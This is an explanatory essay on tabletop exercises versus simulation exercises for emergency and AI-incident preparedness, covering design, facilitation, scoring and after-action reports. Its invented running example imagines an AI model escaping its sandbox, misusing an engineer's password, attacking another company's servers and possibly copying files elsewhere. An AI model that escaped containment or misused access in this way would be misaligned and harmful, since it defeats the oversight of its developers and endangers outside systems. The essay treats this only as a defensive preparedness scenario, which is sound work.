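# Scenario discussions in place of simulation exercises: what they show about readiness for incidents, including AI model incidents

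## What a scenario discussion is and what it stands in for

A scenario discussion is a facilitated meeting in which people say how they would respond to a hypothetical incident, without carrying out the response. Most organisations call it a tabletop exercise, and British ones sometimes call it a desktop exercise. A facilitator describes an emergency, such as a flood, a cyberattack or a runway crash, the participants explain what they would do, and someone writes down the problems that come up. Hospitals, airports and city governments all use the format. AI developers, meaning companies that train advanced AI models and run them internally or for customers, can use it too. They may have to respond to a model incident, in which one of their own models causes serious harm or comes close to it.

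An incident is an event that threatens harm or disruption and that an organisation cannot handle through its ordinary routine. A response plan sets out who takes charge, whom they call, and which systems they shut down or restart. Preparedness is both the ability to carry out such a response and the work of acquiring that ability. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes this work as a cycle of planning, organising and equipping, training, exercising, and improving. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) defines an exercise as an activity, "delivered through discussion or action", that develops, assesses or validates plans, procedures and capabilities.

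Because that definition covers both talking and doing, an organisation can truthfully report that it has exercised a plan nobody has ever carried out. The UK government's *Business Continuity Management*, a guide for emergency services and other local responders, counts a desk check of a written plan as an exercise. It also warns that people may place false confidence in a plan until they have exercised it and proved it workable.

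### The seven exercise types

HSEEP has seven types of exercise, four on the discussion side and three on the operations side.

| Type | What participants do | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations or a panel, with little interaction | Learn about a new or changed plan |
| Workshop | Work in groups to write something | Produce a draft plan, procedure or mutual-aid agreement |
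| Tabletop (scenario discussion) | Say how they would handle the problems in a scenario | Understand roles and find weak points in a plan |
| Game | Make decisions, often in opposing teams, under rules that govern the consequences | Explore choices and what follows from them |
| Drill | Carry out a single operation or function, usually within one organisation | Check a procedure against a set standard |
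| Functional exercise | Run the response in real time, usually at management level, while the movement of resources is simulated | Evaluate command and coordination |
| Full-scale exercise | Send people and equipment to a site and respond as they would to a real incident | Try out the whole response, often across several agencies |

The California Hospital Association's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* uses a contamination emergency to illustrate operations-based exercises. In a drill, a fire department practises decontamination on its own. A functional exercise tests coordination between command centres without "boots on the ground". In a full-scale exercise, firefighters decontaminate mock victims. In a scenario discussion of the same emergency, a fire officer would tell the others that the crew would set up a decontamination line, and the conversation would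 move on. Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* lists the "player action" in a tabletop as nominal.

A functional exercise can look much like a tabletop, since in both, people sit in a room and no vehicles are sent out. But staff in a functional exercise have to perform their part of the response in real time. They place a call and wait for an answer, while tabletop participants only have to say that they would place it.

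In the strict sense, simulation exercises are functional and full-scale exercises, in which people carry out their response to a staged incident. Medical researchers often use the phrase more loosely. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, for example, includes tabletops and workshops. "Tabletop" is also used loosely. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed thirteen studies and grouped them into three rather different activities, so a finding about one may not hold for the others. Two studies had individual responders rehearse the rules for sorting casualties, seven trained teams in making decisions, and four dealt with coordination between agencies.

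### What talking saves

Public prices for exercises are scarce, but contract papers from the City of Santa Ana, California, contain several undated lists of estimates. One contractor estimated $25,000 to $50,000 for a tabletop and $5,000 to $25,000 for a seminar. Another estimated $55,000 to $100,000 for a functional exercise and $30,000 to $75,000 for a drill. In another list from the city, a full-scale exercise with 30 to 50 participants was priced at $150,000. By these estimates, a full-scale exercise costs three to six times as much as a tabletop. A drill can cost no more than a tabletop, however, so expense is a poor reason not to test a single critical procedure.

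Fees for full-scale exercises can also be as low as those for tabletops. A company bidding for work in Santa Ana cited a 2024–2025 contract, worth $375,522, to design and develop a series for the San Francisco Bay Area that included eight full-scale exercises. That is about $47,000 each, which is within the tabletop range. But a contractor's fee doesn't cover participants' time, which can be the larger burden in a full-scale exercise. For a series of one-day exercises on mass shootings, Santa Ana specified at least 100 police and fire personnel at each. An eight-hour day would take at least 800 person-hours, not counting the time of planners or of colleagues who cover the participants' shifts.

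Scenario discussions usually take far less staff time. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* covers 31 tabletops held with US health departments between 2003 and 2006, for which the departments' only expense was staff time. One took five people two hours (10 person-hours), and another took 44 people six hours (264 person-hours). But Exercise Elsa, a tabletop in Manchester in March 2017, occupied 108 healthcare staff for a day, about as much staff time as one of Santa Ana's field exercises. Tabletops also take time to prepare. The annexes to the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), a British government manual, describe them as needing relatively little preparation, but the sample timeline for one spans about three months.

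The formats differ more in disruption than in fees. A full-scale exercise needs a large site, and FEMA tells organisers to monitor the safety of props and special effects. The Cabinet Office wants an extra control team to keep the public apart from the players wherever people could wander in. In one request for bids, Santa Ana noted that every drill, functional exercise and full-scale exercise would need prior environmental and historic-preservation approval from FEMA and the state. It stated no such requirement for discussions.

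Some reasons for choosing discussion would remain even if simulation were free. One is that certain systems have to stay on. The Cabinet Office's manual includes a sample tabletop exercise in which an organisation loses all its computer systems without warning and, a day later, the use of an office. Participants discuss both losses in four hours while the real systems keep running. To simulate the first loss in full, the organisation would have to shut those systems down. The UK government's guide offers a middle course, which is to run selected operations from an alternative site for a fixed time, in a way that does not jeopardise normal business.

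Another reason to choose a discussion is that senior people can spare an afternoon more easily than several days, and their decisions (whether to close a site, what to tell the public) lend themselves to discussion. A small closed meeting also suits secret material better than an event with a hundred participants and observers, although the Cabinet Office points out that a high security classification can exclude people the exercise needs. Finally, a facilitator can skip the waiting by saying "it is now the next morning", and so bring the group to problems that a real-time exercise might never reach.

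### Three purposes and three different claims

The UK government's guide gives exercises three purposes: to validate and improve existing arrangements, to train staff in their roles, and to test whether procedures and systems work.

Official bodies disagree about which of these purposes matters most. The Emergency Planning College (2016), which trains British officials, held that exercises exist primarily to examine, test and validate arrangements, and treated skills as a possible extra benefit. The Pediatric Pandemic Network's *Tabletop Exercise (TTX) Toolkit* goes further and rules out planning and training, leaving only the evaluation and revision of plans. The Cabinet Office, by contrast, includes training in its definition of an exercise. The disagreement matters because the claim that a discussion can replace a simulation means something different for each purpose and needs different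 evidence.

The claim for training is that people who talk through a response learn about as much as people who act it out. Researchers can check this by testing the participants, without checking whether the organisation's telephones or backups work. The claim is plausible for knowledge of roles and plans, but much less so for manual skills or staying calm under pressure. For example, describing how to put on a protective suit doesn't teach someone to do it.

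The case for improving a plan through discussion instead of simulation is that discussion reveals the same faults, or enough of them to justify the saving. A fault found in discussion is just as real as one found in a simulation. If two departments learn in a meeting that each expected the other to notify the regulator, they can correct the plan that afternoon. But discussion gives much weaker evidence that a plan has no faults. *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* describes a trauma centre's exercise with 103 people made up as casualties, in which staff discovered problems that earlier tabletop exercises had missed.

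Testing readiness asks the most of a discussion, because it requires an inference from what people say to what the organisation would do. The Cabinet Office's model exercise contains a good example. With every computer system down, the facilitator asks the players to confirm that they can still pay all staff on the usual date. Suppose a finance manager answers that the team would pay everyone through a standby arrangement with the bank. For this to show that staff would get their money, a good deal has to be true:

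- the manager, or a deputy if the manager is away, would think of the standby arrangement on the day and choose it;
- the arrangement works, and somebody who is present has the credentials for it;
- the bank's contact picks up the telephone;
- all of this takes less time than remains before payday.

The conversation is evidence mainly about the first item, and even there it shows only what a calm person thinks of when asked. The team would learn more about the credentials by sending one small payment through the standby arrangement as a drill than from any amount of discussion.

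FEMA defines a capability by the performance of tasks to target levels under specified conditions. It lists validating capabilities among the goals of a functional exercise, but validating plans and procedures among the goals of a tabletop. Evaluators can also take measurements when people carry out tasks. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, assessors at four Swiss hospitals recorded the time needed to gather a crisis team, which fell from 23 minutes in one exercise to 5 in the next. A scenario discussion cannot provide this measurement because the team gathers before the scenario starts.

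The Cabinet Office states in its model report that the tabletop did not test individuals' competence and involved no live play. Organisations that cite such a meeting as proof of readiness are claiming more for it than its designers did.

### The substitution question

Official guidance mostly avoids the problem by treating discussion as a step toward more complex exercises. FEMA recommends a series of exercises that build on one another and increase in complexity, though it adds that the order need not be strictly linear. In this series, a full-scale exercise tries out plans that people may have developed in discussion and refined in smaller exercises.

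*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes how Manchester's health services followed this order in 2017. The region had a new plan for distributing large numbers of casualties among its hospitals. On 22 March, participants in Exercise Elsa discussed how they would use the plan for around 400 imagined casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff worked through a scenario with 187 casualties in real time. Ambulance services allocated patients to hospitals according to preset capacities, and the hospitals practised triage and care planning as patient information arrived. The discussion prepared people for the simulation rather than replacing it, and the simulation could then show whether they had understood the plan and whether it worked at speed.

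Many organisations hold a scenario discussion but do not go on to run a simulation exercise. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* gives the usual reason, which is that full-scale exercises require planning, trained staff and money that poorer health systems cannot routinely provide, so a tabletop is more feasible. This is a good reason to hold a tabletop when the alternative is to do nothing, but it does not show that an organisation would learn the same things from a tabletop as from a simulation.

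Simulation exercises have weaknesses too. They are staged, usually on a date everyone knows, and an organisation can still only infer from them how it would handle a real event. Organisations can also combine the two approaches, discussing the decisions and adding a few drills for the procedures those decisions depend on.

An organisation may hold a scenario discussion about a certain kind of incident without running a simulation exercise of it. The substitution question is how strongly what people said in that discussion supports the conclusion that the organisation would detect such an incident, decide what to do and do it in time. The second part of the question is how much stronger that support would be if they had acted out the response.

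## How a scenario discussion is built, run and scored

How much people learn from a scenario discussion depends on the preparation and follow-up as well as the conversation. Organisers first set objectives, write a scenario to suit them and choose the participants. They prepare injects, which are new pieces of information that move the scenario on. During the session, a facilitator presents each inject and asks questions about it while observers take notes. A short debrief follows. Somebody then writes an after-action report, managers assign corrections, and the organisation should eventually test whether they worked.

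An invented example illustrates the steps. The managers of an AI developer want to know how their staff would respond if a new model being tested in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have no internet connection, reached the internet. They set aside a weekday morning for staff to talk through a scenario in which the company learns of this on a Saturday night.

### Objectives, scenario and participants

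The managers' first draft of an objective is "to test our readiness for a model incident". Nobody would be able to tell at the end of the morning whether the group had met it. FEMA asks for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and gives the example of city staff who must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. That objective suits an exercise in which staff actually send the alert. In a discussion, the objective has to be something people can do by talking, such as making a decision or finding the part of the plan that applies. The company settles on two objectives. The weekend on-call staff should work out who is allowed to stop a test, and decide whether to stop this one, within ten minutes of hearing about the first alert. The senior managers should agree on what they would need to know before testing resumed.

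Professional organisers find this hard too. Hurley, a reporter for the trade site IT Brew, interviewed several of them in late 2026. Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, wants objectives to be measurable. His example for a technical team is to practise documented procedures "while identifying ad hoc or improvised actions". An observer could count the improvised actions, but the objective doesn't specify how many would be too many.

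It also matters whether the organisers want to train people or evaluate them. David Dausey, James Buehler and Nicole Lurie, who ran the 31 health-department tabletops in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, first believed that one session could train staff, build relationships and evaluate the response, but they changed their minds. When a group proposes a bad response, a trainer should stop and help people rethink it, while an evaluator should not step in, because help changes the result. If the aim is to build trust between agencies, pointing out the mistake may embarrass someone. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a single primary aim, although most of the exercises reviewed had several.

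The evidence behind such advice is weak. Of the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, ten described a single exercise, and only six reported enough to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Hardly anyone has run the same exercise in two ways and compared the results. Most of what follows about good design therefore comes from organisers' experience.

FEMA has planners write the objectives first and then the scenario. If planners start from an exciting story, it may never raise the problems they care about. For a set of exercises on pandemic flu, Dausey and colleagues first agreed with local officials to cover four issues: disease surveillance, extra hospital capacity, disease control without drugs, and the use of antivirals. They then wrote a story that raised each one. The AI developer's planners do the same. They want to know who besides the research lead can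 stop a test, so in their story the research lead does not answer the phone.

Small errors in a scenario can disrupt the discussion. Dausey and colleagues found that even an outdated hospital name could take participants out of their roles. If the developer's planners get the name of a monitoring tool wrong, the engineers may spend ten minutes explaining why the alert could not have happened.

Exercises tend to rehearse well-anticipated events that run to plan, according to *Emergency planning and management in health care*. If the first fix always works, participants have no reason to discuss a second. The developer's planners therefore write the scenario so that stopping the model still leaves open the question of what it did while it was online.

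Next, the planners choose whom to invite. Chambers and colleagues report that when the right people were missing, groups made wrong assumptions about what the absent people could do. But adding people can also cause problems, particularly if they are senior. Dausey and colleagues warn that participants may be less willing to take risks or make mistakes depending on who else is in the room. For example, if the chief executive opens with "obviously we'd pull the plug", the on-call engineer may not want to admit that they don't have permission to do that.

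One remedy is to put people of similar rank in separate groups and bring them together at the end. Another is to bring people in as the scenario calls for them. When Dausey and colleagues tried this with the police, participants were generally critical because they felt they learned less about one another's work. The developer's managers accept that drawback because their aim is to evaluate. The chief executive waits outside until someone in the room says they would call.

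### The session

On the morning of the session, the participants receive a short background paper about the model and the test. Only the facilitator and the observers have the guide with the injects and questions. The session lasts three hours, with about half an hour for each of four injects and the rest for introductions and a debrief. The table shows each inject, the question that follows it, a weak and a strong answer, and the finding the observers recorded.

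| Inject | Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Finding recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 21:40. An alert shows a machine in the sandbox sending data to an outside address. The research lead does not answer the phone. | Who decides in the next ten minutes whether to stop the test, and what do they decide? | "We'd escalate it to the safety team and look into it." | "The on-call engineer saves the logs and stops the test without waiting for permission, then rings the security lead." | The plan lets only the research lead stop a test and names no deputy. |
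| 22:15. Logs show that the model has been online for six hours and has used an engineer's password. | What do you shut off, in what order, and what else stops working? | "Security would revoke its access." | "We cut the sandbox's network link, then cancel the password and any accounts the model opened with it. Two other teams lose their overnight jobs, and we accept that." | Nobody present knew which systems accept the password. The planners had not invited the infrastructure team, who would know. |
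| 23:30. Another company emails to report break-in attempts from the developer's network. | Who replies tonight, and what do they tell them? | "Legal will respond once we have all the facts." | "The security lead phones within the hour with the times and addresses they need to check their own logs. The lawyer works out which regulators we must notify, and by when." | A strength: the security lead and the lawyer quickly agreed who would call and what to disclose. |
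| Sunday, 08:00. The test has stopped, but engineers cannot tell whether the model left copies of files elsewhere. The research team wants to restart on Monday. | What do you need to know before a restart, and who can refuse one? | "We'd restart once we were confident it was contained." | "Somebody outside the research team has to find the way out, close it and account for the outgoing traffic. The security lead can refuse." | The chief executive and the security lead each believed that the final decision was theirs. The plan has no conditions for a restart. |

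The weak answers aren't wrong, and they would probably pass without comment in an ordinary meeting, but nobody can check them because they leave out who would act, when, and what they would give up by acting. The strong answers are specific enough that a check could show them to be false.

That is how the first finding came about. The on-call engineer said, sensibly and confidently, that they would stop the test themselves. The facilitator asked where the plan allowed this, and the engineer found that only the research lead could give the order. If the facilitator had accepted the engineer's answer, the fault in the plan would have remained.

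Dausey and colleagues argue that facilitators must force decisions within a time limit by asking questions as narrow as "Should schools be closed at this point?" Without such questions, participants can leave wondering what the session achieved. Chambers and colleagues also stress the facilitator's role in getting people past general answers on complicated matters.

A facilitator can press a group for an answer without supplying it. Asking "Who has permission to stop the job?" leaves the group to work out the answer. Asking "You'd stop the job at this point, wouldn't you?" gives the answer away, which spoils the result of an evaluation. Facilitators vary widely in how much they intervene. Dausey and colleagues classed the facilitator's involvement as active in 13 of the 31 health-department tabletops, moderate in 11 and limited in 7. A group that reaches a decision with an active facilitator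 may not reach it alone, so anyone comparing two sessions needs to know how much help each group had.

Observers should keep that record. FEMA separates their job from the facilitator's and recommends people who know the subject. A note such as "good discussion of containment" is useless a week later. A better one would read: "22:15 inject. Security lead says revoke the password. Facilitator asks which systems accept it. No one knows." It preserves the order of events and shows that the team found the gap only after a question. FEMA also wants observers to take notes without attribution, so that people can speak without seeing their names next to a mistake. The developer's observers write down roles instead of names, although in a small company everyone will know who the security lead is.

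### From debrief to retest

Immediately after the session, participants discuss what went well and badly in a debrief, often called a hotwash. The discussion can easily drift to the room temperature or whether the scenario was too far-fetched. In DomPrep's *Creating a New Standard for Evaluating Tabletop Exercises*, exercise consultants John Duda and Scott Glick advise participants to use this time to discuss their organisation's preparedness and to put comments on logistics in a written form. Dausey and colleagues noticed that participants and facilitators may also tire late in an exercise, which affects how capable they appear. In the Saturday case, the muddle over restarting came at the end of a long morning, so the observers should consider whether tiredness contributed to it.

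One study that Chambers and colleagues reviewed describes a second, "cold" debrief a few weeks later, when people have had time to think. At the developer, the lawyer mentions in this debrief that the phone number for the company's outside counsel reaches an office that closes at weekends, which nobody had thought of during the session.

The after-action report sets out the findings, their causes and what the organisation should change. FEMA asks evaluators to compare what happened with what the plans called for, and to keep asking why until they reach the most basic cause. For the first finding, the immediate cause is that the plan names one person. A deeper cause is that the research team wrote the plan for office hours and nobody from the on-call rota read it. If the report covers only the immediate cause, the organisation will just add a new name to the plan, but if it also covers the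 deeper one, on-call staff may read the other plans as well.

Managers then meet to agree on the corrections, each with an owner and a deadline. "Improve weekend escalation" would fail for the same reason as a vague objective. The developer instead agrees that by 1 March the head of research will amend the plan so that any on-call engineer can stop a test, and will give those engineers the system permissions to do it.

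FEMA's example of a good correction is a city seminar on roles and responsibilities, meant to clear up confusion between agencies that respond to chemical spills. The example sets one date for finishing the seminar plans and another for deciding whom to invite. But the city can meet both dates, hold the seminar and leave the agencies as confused as before, because the correction specifies an activity but not its effect. FEMA does tell organisations to track corrections until they are complete and, what is more demanding, to have a way of validating the ones they have carried out.

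A retest of the Saturday case could be a drill. One weekend in March, the security lead asks the on-call engineer, without warning, to stop a harmless job in the sandbox, and times the response. Suppose it takes 25 minutes. The head of research has amended the plan, but only half of the engineers have received the permissions, and this one had to wake a colleague. A tracking sheet would have shown the correction as complete, and so, probably, would a repeat of the discussion, since everyone now knows the right answer.

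### How observers score a discussion

Organisations that want more than a list of findings can also rate performance. In the United States, observers usually do this with an exercise evaluation guide, a form they fill in for each capability being tested. FEMA builds the form from capability targets, each made up of an action, the amount required and a time limit. A target for chemical spills might require responders to contain a given number of leaks within a given number of hours. Under each target, the form lists critical tasks, the actions people must take to meet it.

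HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2023) provides four ratings for how well people did a task: P ("performed without challenges"), S (some difficulty), M (serious difficulty) and U (could not do it at all).

The US Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) has the same four ratings. For a P, people must have completed the tasks in a way that achieved the objective and did not interfere with other activities.

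The word "performed" is hard to apply to a discussion. In the first inject, for example, the group correctly decided within four minutes that the on-call engineer should stop the test, then found that the plan did not allow it. One observer might give a P because the decision was quick and correct. Another might give an M because the engineer had no authority to carry it out. A third might refuse to rate the task at all because nobody stopped anything. All three observers would have a defensible reading of the form.

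A checklist set in advance reduces this kind of disagreement. Before the session, the developer's planners could list what they hope to hear after the first inject:

- somebody names a person who can stop a test at the weekend;
- the group decides whether to stop this one within ten minutes;
- somebody says that the logs must survive the shutdown;
- somebody checks the decision against the plan.

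Observers then mark each item as mentioned unprompted, mentioned after a prompt, or not mentioned. The three observers would now probably mark the items the same way. They might still disagree about how serious the result is, but they would be using the same record. Planners need to write the list before the discussion, because afterwards they may be tempted to decide that whatever the group said was what they had hoped for.

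Checklists have a weakness too, because participants get credit only for what the planners thought of, even if they have a better idea. The planners may also be wrong about what matters. Dausey and colleagues used checklists in some of their exercises, but reported that they lacked an evidence base for what the best performance would look like. This problem is worse for a new kind of emergency. A health department planning for smallpox can draw on past outbreaks, but few companies have much experience of a model that gets out of its test environment.

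Participants can also do the scoring. In DomPrep, Duda and Glick, two executives of a company that sells exercises, propose an "XF Score". Participants rate their agreement with eight kinds of statement on a scale from 1 to 5, and the organisers multiply the answers by two or three according to importance. The statements include that the exercise revealed a gap in the organisation's capabilities and that it improved the organisation's ability to respond. Agreement with either raises the score, so a session that exposed a disastrous gap could score near the top. That is reasonable for a measure of whether the session was worth holding, but the score does not measure readiness.

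### Whether the scores can be trusted

A score has to be reliable and valid. *The Incident Management Measurement Tool (IMMT)* defines a reliable measure as one that gives similar results under consistent conditions, and a valid measure as one that reflects what it is meant to measure. Two observers who always agree have a reliable measure, but it isn't a valid measure of readiness if both are scoring how well the security lead speaks.

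There is little direct evidence on whether observers of a discussion agree. The best comparison comes from first aid. In *Assessing bystander first aid*, 19 ambulance staff watched eight films of bystanders helping a casualty and rated the first aid. The study measured their agreement with the statistic Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical ratings. Agreement was 0.975 on controlling bleeding and 0.838 on the recovery position, but 0.660 on managing the airway and 0.570 on the overall quality of the first aid.

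The raters therefore agreed most on specific, visible actions and least on the general judgement. This supports checklists over overall ratings, but only by analogy. The ambulance staff all watched the same film of people performing physical actions, whereas observers at an exercise may sit at different tables and hear different conversations. Much of what those observers judge is also closer to "overall quality" than to whether somebody pressed on a wound.

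Training facilitators to score helps when a question has a right answer. In the two casualty-sorting studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, facilitators practised scoring together beforehand, worked from reference sheets and read from a script. This works because someone can decide each imaginary patient's correct category in advance. Facilitators have no such reference sheet for scoring what a team would tell a company whose servers its AI model may have attacked.

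Several researchers have instead tested questionnaires in which participants assess their own agencies. Savoia, Testa and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Public Health Capabilities During Emergency Preparedness Tabletop Exercises*, set out to develop a valid and reliable tool for this. An earlier study, *Leadership, communication, and social networking in public health emergency preparedness* (2007), drew on 400 participants in five tabletops in Massachusetts and Maine. The researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to related questions correlate. A high alpha means that the questions about, say, leadership seem to measure the same thing. It cannot show that two independent observers would agree, or that a town whose staff rate its leadership highly would be well led in an epidemic.

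Few such tools exist, also. *Tools for Assessment of Country Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies* screened 1,459 journal articles and found only two tools that met its quality criteria, one of them for evaluating exercises. It looked for ways to assess whole countries, so it may have left out tools for a single organisation. But tools for evaluating simulation exercises seem to be scarce too. *Inter-Agency Communication and Operations Capabilities during a Hospital Functional Exercise* (2012) tested a tool for functional exercises and noted that few earlier studies had tried to validate one.

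The strongest test of validity would be to compare an organisation's scores with how it later performs in a real emergency. Most studies measure much less than that. Of the 13 that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, ten measured what participants thought of the exercise and ten measured what they learned. Only two measured whether participants later behaved differently at work, and only three measured whether anything changed in the organisation.

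An organisation can at least easily check whether its own observers score consistently. Two of them score the same session without conferring and then compare their forms, as two evaluators did for six hospital tabletop drills in *Providing telenursing care for victims*. If they disagree on half of the items, the total score means little.

Actions are easier to score than talk, mainly because observers can time them. Bradshaw and Bartenfeld (2009), in *Exercise Evaluation Guides*, observed that the measures in the US Department of Homeland Security's guides mostly concern timeliness, and occasionally the percentage of the work that people complete. In the March drill, two observers with watches would both write down 25 minutes. In the discussion, the engineer said that stopping the test would take "five minutes, maybe ten". That is an estimate, and recording it as a result would show only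 how long the engineer expects the task to take. The observer can time only how long the group took to decide.

Silence in a discussion is also hard to interpret. Observers of a drill can see whether the engineer saves the logs. If nobody in a discussion mentions saving them, the participants may have forgotten, or they may have thought it too obvious to say. The facilitator can ask, but the question reminds them, so their answer doesn't show whether they would have remembered on their own.

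### What after-action reports contain, and what becomes of them

Because scores are so uncertain, a discussion's list of faults and corrections is usually more useful than its score. The list helps only if it is specific and somebody acts on it.

Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012), in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, examined 91 reports from a national US government database for emergency managers. Of these, 55 covered the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009–2010 and 36 covered hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. Because these were all real events, the reports are evidence of how agencies write up experience in general, and exercise reports may be better or worse. Two reviewers independently sorted the statements in each report by the problem they described.

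The reviewers found many recommendations too generic to act on. One agency wrote that it needed to "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but did not explain what the plan would contain. Many reports gave no examples of what had gone wrong and no analysis of the root causes. The study gives no count of either fault. Among the reports that covered at least one of the three capabilities under study, 67% organised their text by capability, which lets readers compare agencies.

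More than 90% of the reports on hurricanes had no observations about warning and informing the public, which is a large part of responding to a hurricane. A reader cannot tell whether the warnings went smoothly or nobody examined them. The problems that agencies did describe were familiar. Of 179 statements about running an emergency operations centre, 42 concerned confusion over roles and responsibilities, the same kind of fault as the developer's argument over who decides on a restart. Savoia and colleagues suggest that planners build such recurring problems into their exercises.

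Reports may be vague because of staff shortages, political concerns, or worry that higher levels of government would use them to hold agencies to account, according to Savoia and colleagues. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* adds legal liability to these obstacles. A private company has at least as much reason to worry about liability, since a list of known weaknesses could be awkward in court if the company had not fixed them. The same paper concludes that people are most likely to learn from after action reviews when they choose incidents for their learning value, hear from a wide range of participants, allow time for reflection and use methods such as root-cause analysis.

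None of these studies reports how often organisations complete their corrections, and the rate is largely unknown. Dausey and colleagues found fairly consistently that health departments identified gaps that earlier exercises or real events had already exposed but nobody had yet addressed. The departments blamed a lack of time and not knowing how to make the change. Because the exercises differed so much, the researchers did not count how many departments had each problem.

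Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) heard similar complaints when they interviewed 23 health managers from ten Iranian provinces for *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies*. The managers described organisations that drew up no corrective plan after an exercise, lacked reliable tools for evaluating it, or treated it as a performance. Interviews like these show that such problems exist in some places, but not how common they are.

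Outsiders can seldom check for themselves, because organisations rarely publish a second report to compare with the first. In *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, Brennan and Abimbola (2024) searched a World Health Organization website and the wider literature for reviews of health emergencies with a comparable follow-up. They found three pairs. One covered Lassa fever in Nigeria in 2017 and 2018, and the others covered COVID-19 in Botswana and in South Sudan in 2020 and 2021.

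Dausey and colleagues changed how their sessions ended because gaps had gone unaddressed. Before leaving, each health department ranked the problems it had found and drafted a first plan of action for at most three.

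## How well the scenarios and participants represent real incidents

A health department can rank only the problems that its scenario raised, and the AI developer in the invented example has the same difficulty. If it corrects every fault found in its Saturday-night discussion, but its next incident is a customer using a model to run a fraud, much of that work won't help. How far the company can generalise from the session depends on representativeness, meaning how well the scenarios and participants match the incidents that could occur and the people who would respond.

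### Coverage

Planners can treat a scenario as a sample from all the incidents that could happen. They divide those incidents into types and estimate the probability that the next serious incident will be of each type. Coverage is the sum of the probabilities of the types they have exercised. The table shows this calculation for the AI developer, with invented numbers.

| Incident type | Probability | Harm (arbitrary units) | Probability × harm |
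|---|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses a model | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A faulty update makes a model give dangerous advice | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Customer data leaks | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| A model escapes from its test environment | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Thieves copy a model | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 3.00 |

The company has time for two sessions. If the planners choose the two most likely types, misuse and a faulty update, coverage is 70%, but those types account for 0.70 of the 3.00 units of expected harm, or 23%. If they choose escape and theft, coverage falls to 15% and the share of expected harm rises to 67%. Ideally, they would count only the harm that a good response could prevent. Once thieves have copied a model, even a fast response may recover little, which would lower the priority of a session on theft.

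One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that AI risks are poorly suited to ranking by likelihood because experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), also says planners should give likelihood less weight, because unlikely events need planning too. Rough estimates can still be good enough for some choices. For example, even if the developer's planners have overestimated the chance of an escape threefold, its expected harm is still slightly higher than that of a faulty update.

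### What four clean sessions can show

An organisation can also handle one incident well and fail at the next. Suppose the developer draws four scenarios at random, so that each type is as likely to come up as it would be in reality, and staff do well in all four sessions. If they would fail in a share *f* of real incidents, and every session exposed the failure whenever there was one, the chance of four clean sessions would be (1 − *f*)⁴. That chance is about 5% when *f* is 53%. Under the usual 95% convention, a failure rate is ruled out only if it makes the result less than 5% likely, so four clean sessions are compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 53%.

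The true rate may be far lower, but four sessions are too few to establish that. Ten clean sessions would lower the limit to 26%, and 29 would lower it below 10%. At two sessions a year, 29 sessions would take more than fourteen years, and by then the staff, models and plans would be different from those in the early sessions.

Even this overstates what discussion can show, because nobody has to find the password or wake the engineer. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that discussion exposes only half of the failures that would occur in a real response. A company that would fail in every incident would then have a 0.5⁴ chance, or about 6%, of four clean sessions. Because that is above 5%, the company could not rule out even a 100% failure rate at the 95% confidence level.

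### Why scenarios are not random draws

Recent events influence which scenarios planners choose. The Inquiry's timeline of British exercises lists three on SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002–2003, all held by the end of 2004. An Ebola exercise followed in March 2015, during the West African epidemic, and one on MERS, another coronavirus, in February 2016, the year after an outbreak in South Korea. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios drawn up in the years after September 2001 concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this skewed the list of capabilities the government derived from them. Basing exercises on recent events is reasonable because those events show what can happen, but it leaves little time for other scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who ran the UK government's civil contingencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that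 the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios.

Planners also have reasons to avoid scenarios that would embarrass their superiors or that nobody could solve. For example, they might avoid one in which the chief executive had overruled a safety warning, or one in which the model had already copied itself to a thousand machines and participants might conclude that they could do nothing. This bias is hard to document because people seldom write down the ideas they reject.

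Scenarios are also biased toward what the plan already covers, because planners often base both on the same risk assessment. Anything the assessment leaves out is then missing from both, so the exercise shows only that the plan suits the scenario.

Real incidents are also not independent of one another. Betsy Soehren Jones, a consultant whom Hurley interviewed, runs exercises for energy companies and sometimes combines a natural disaster with a cyberattack. Jones argues that a hostile state would attack during a storm, because that is when a utility is weakest. A company that discusses storms and cyberattacks in separate sessions may still be unprepared for both at once.

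### The case for an untypical scenario

Some planners would reply that an exercise need not be typical, because an organisation that can handle a severe incident can handle a milder one. This is true when incidents differ mainly in size. For example, a hospital that can find beds for 200 casualties can find them for 20. A severe scenario also shows what fails first, which a routine one may never reveal.

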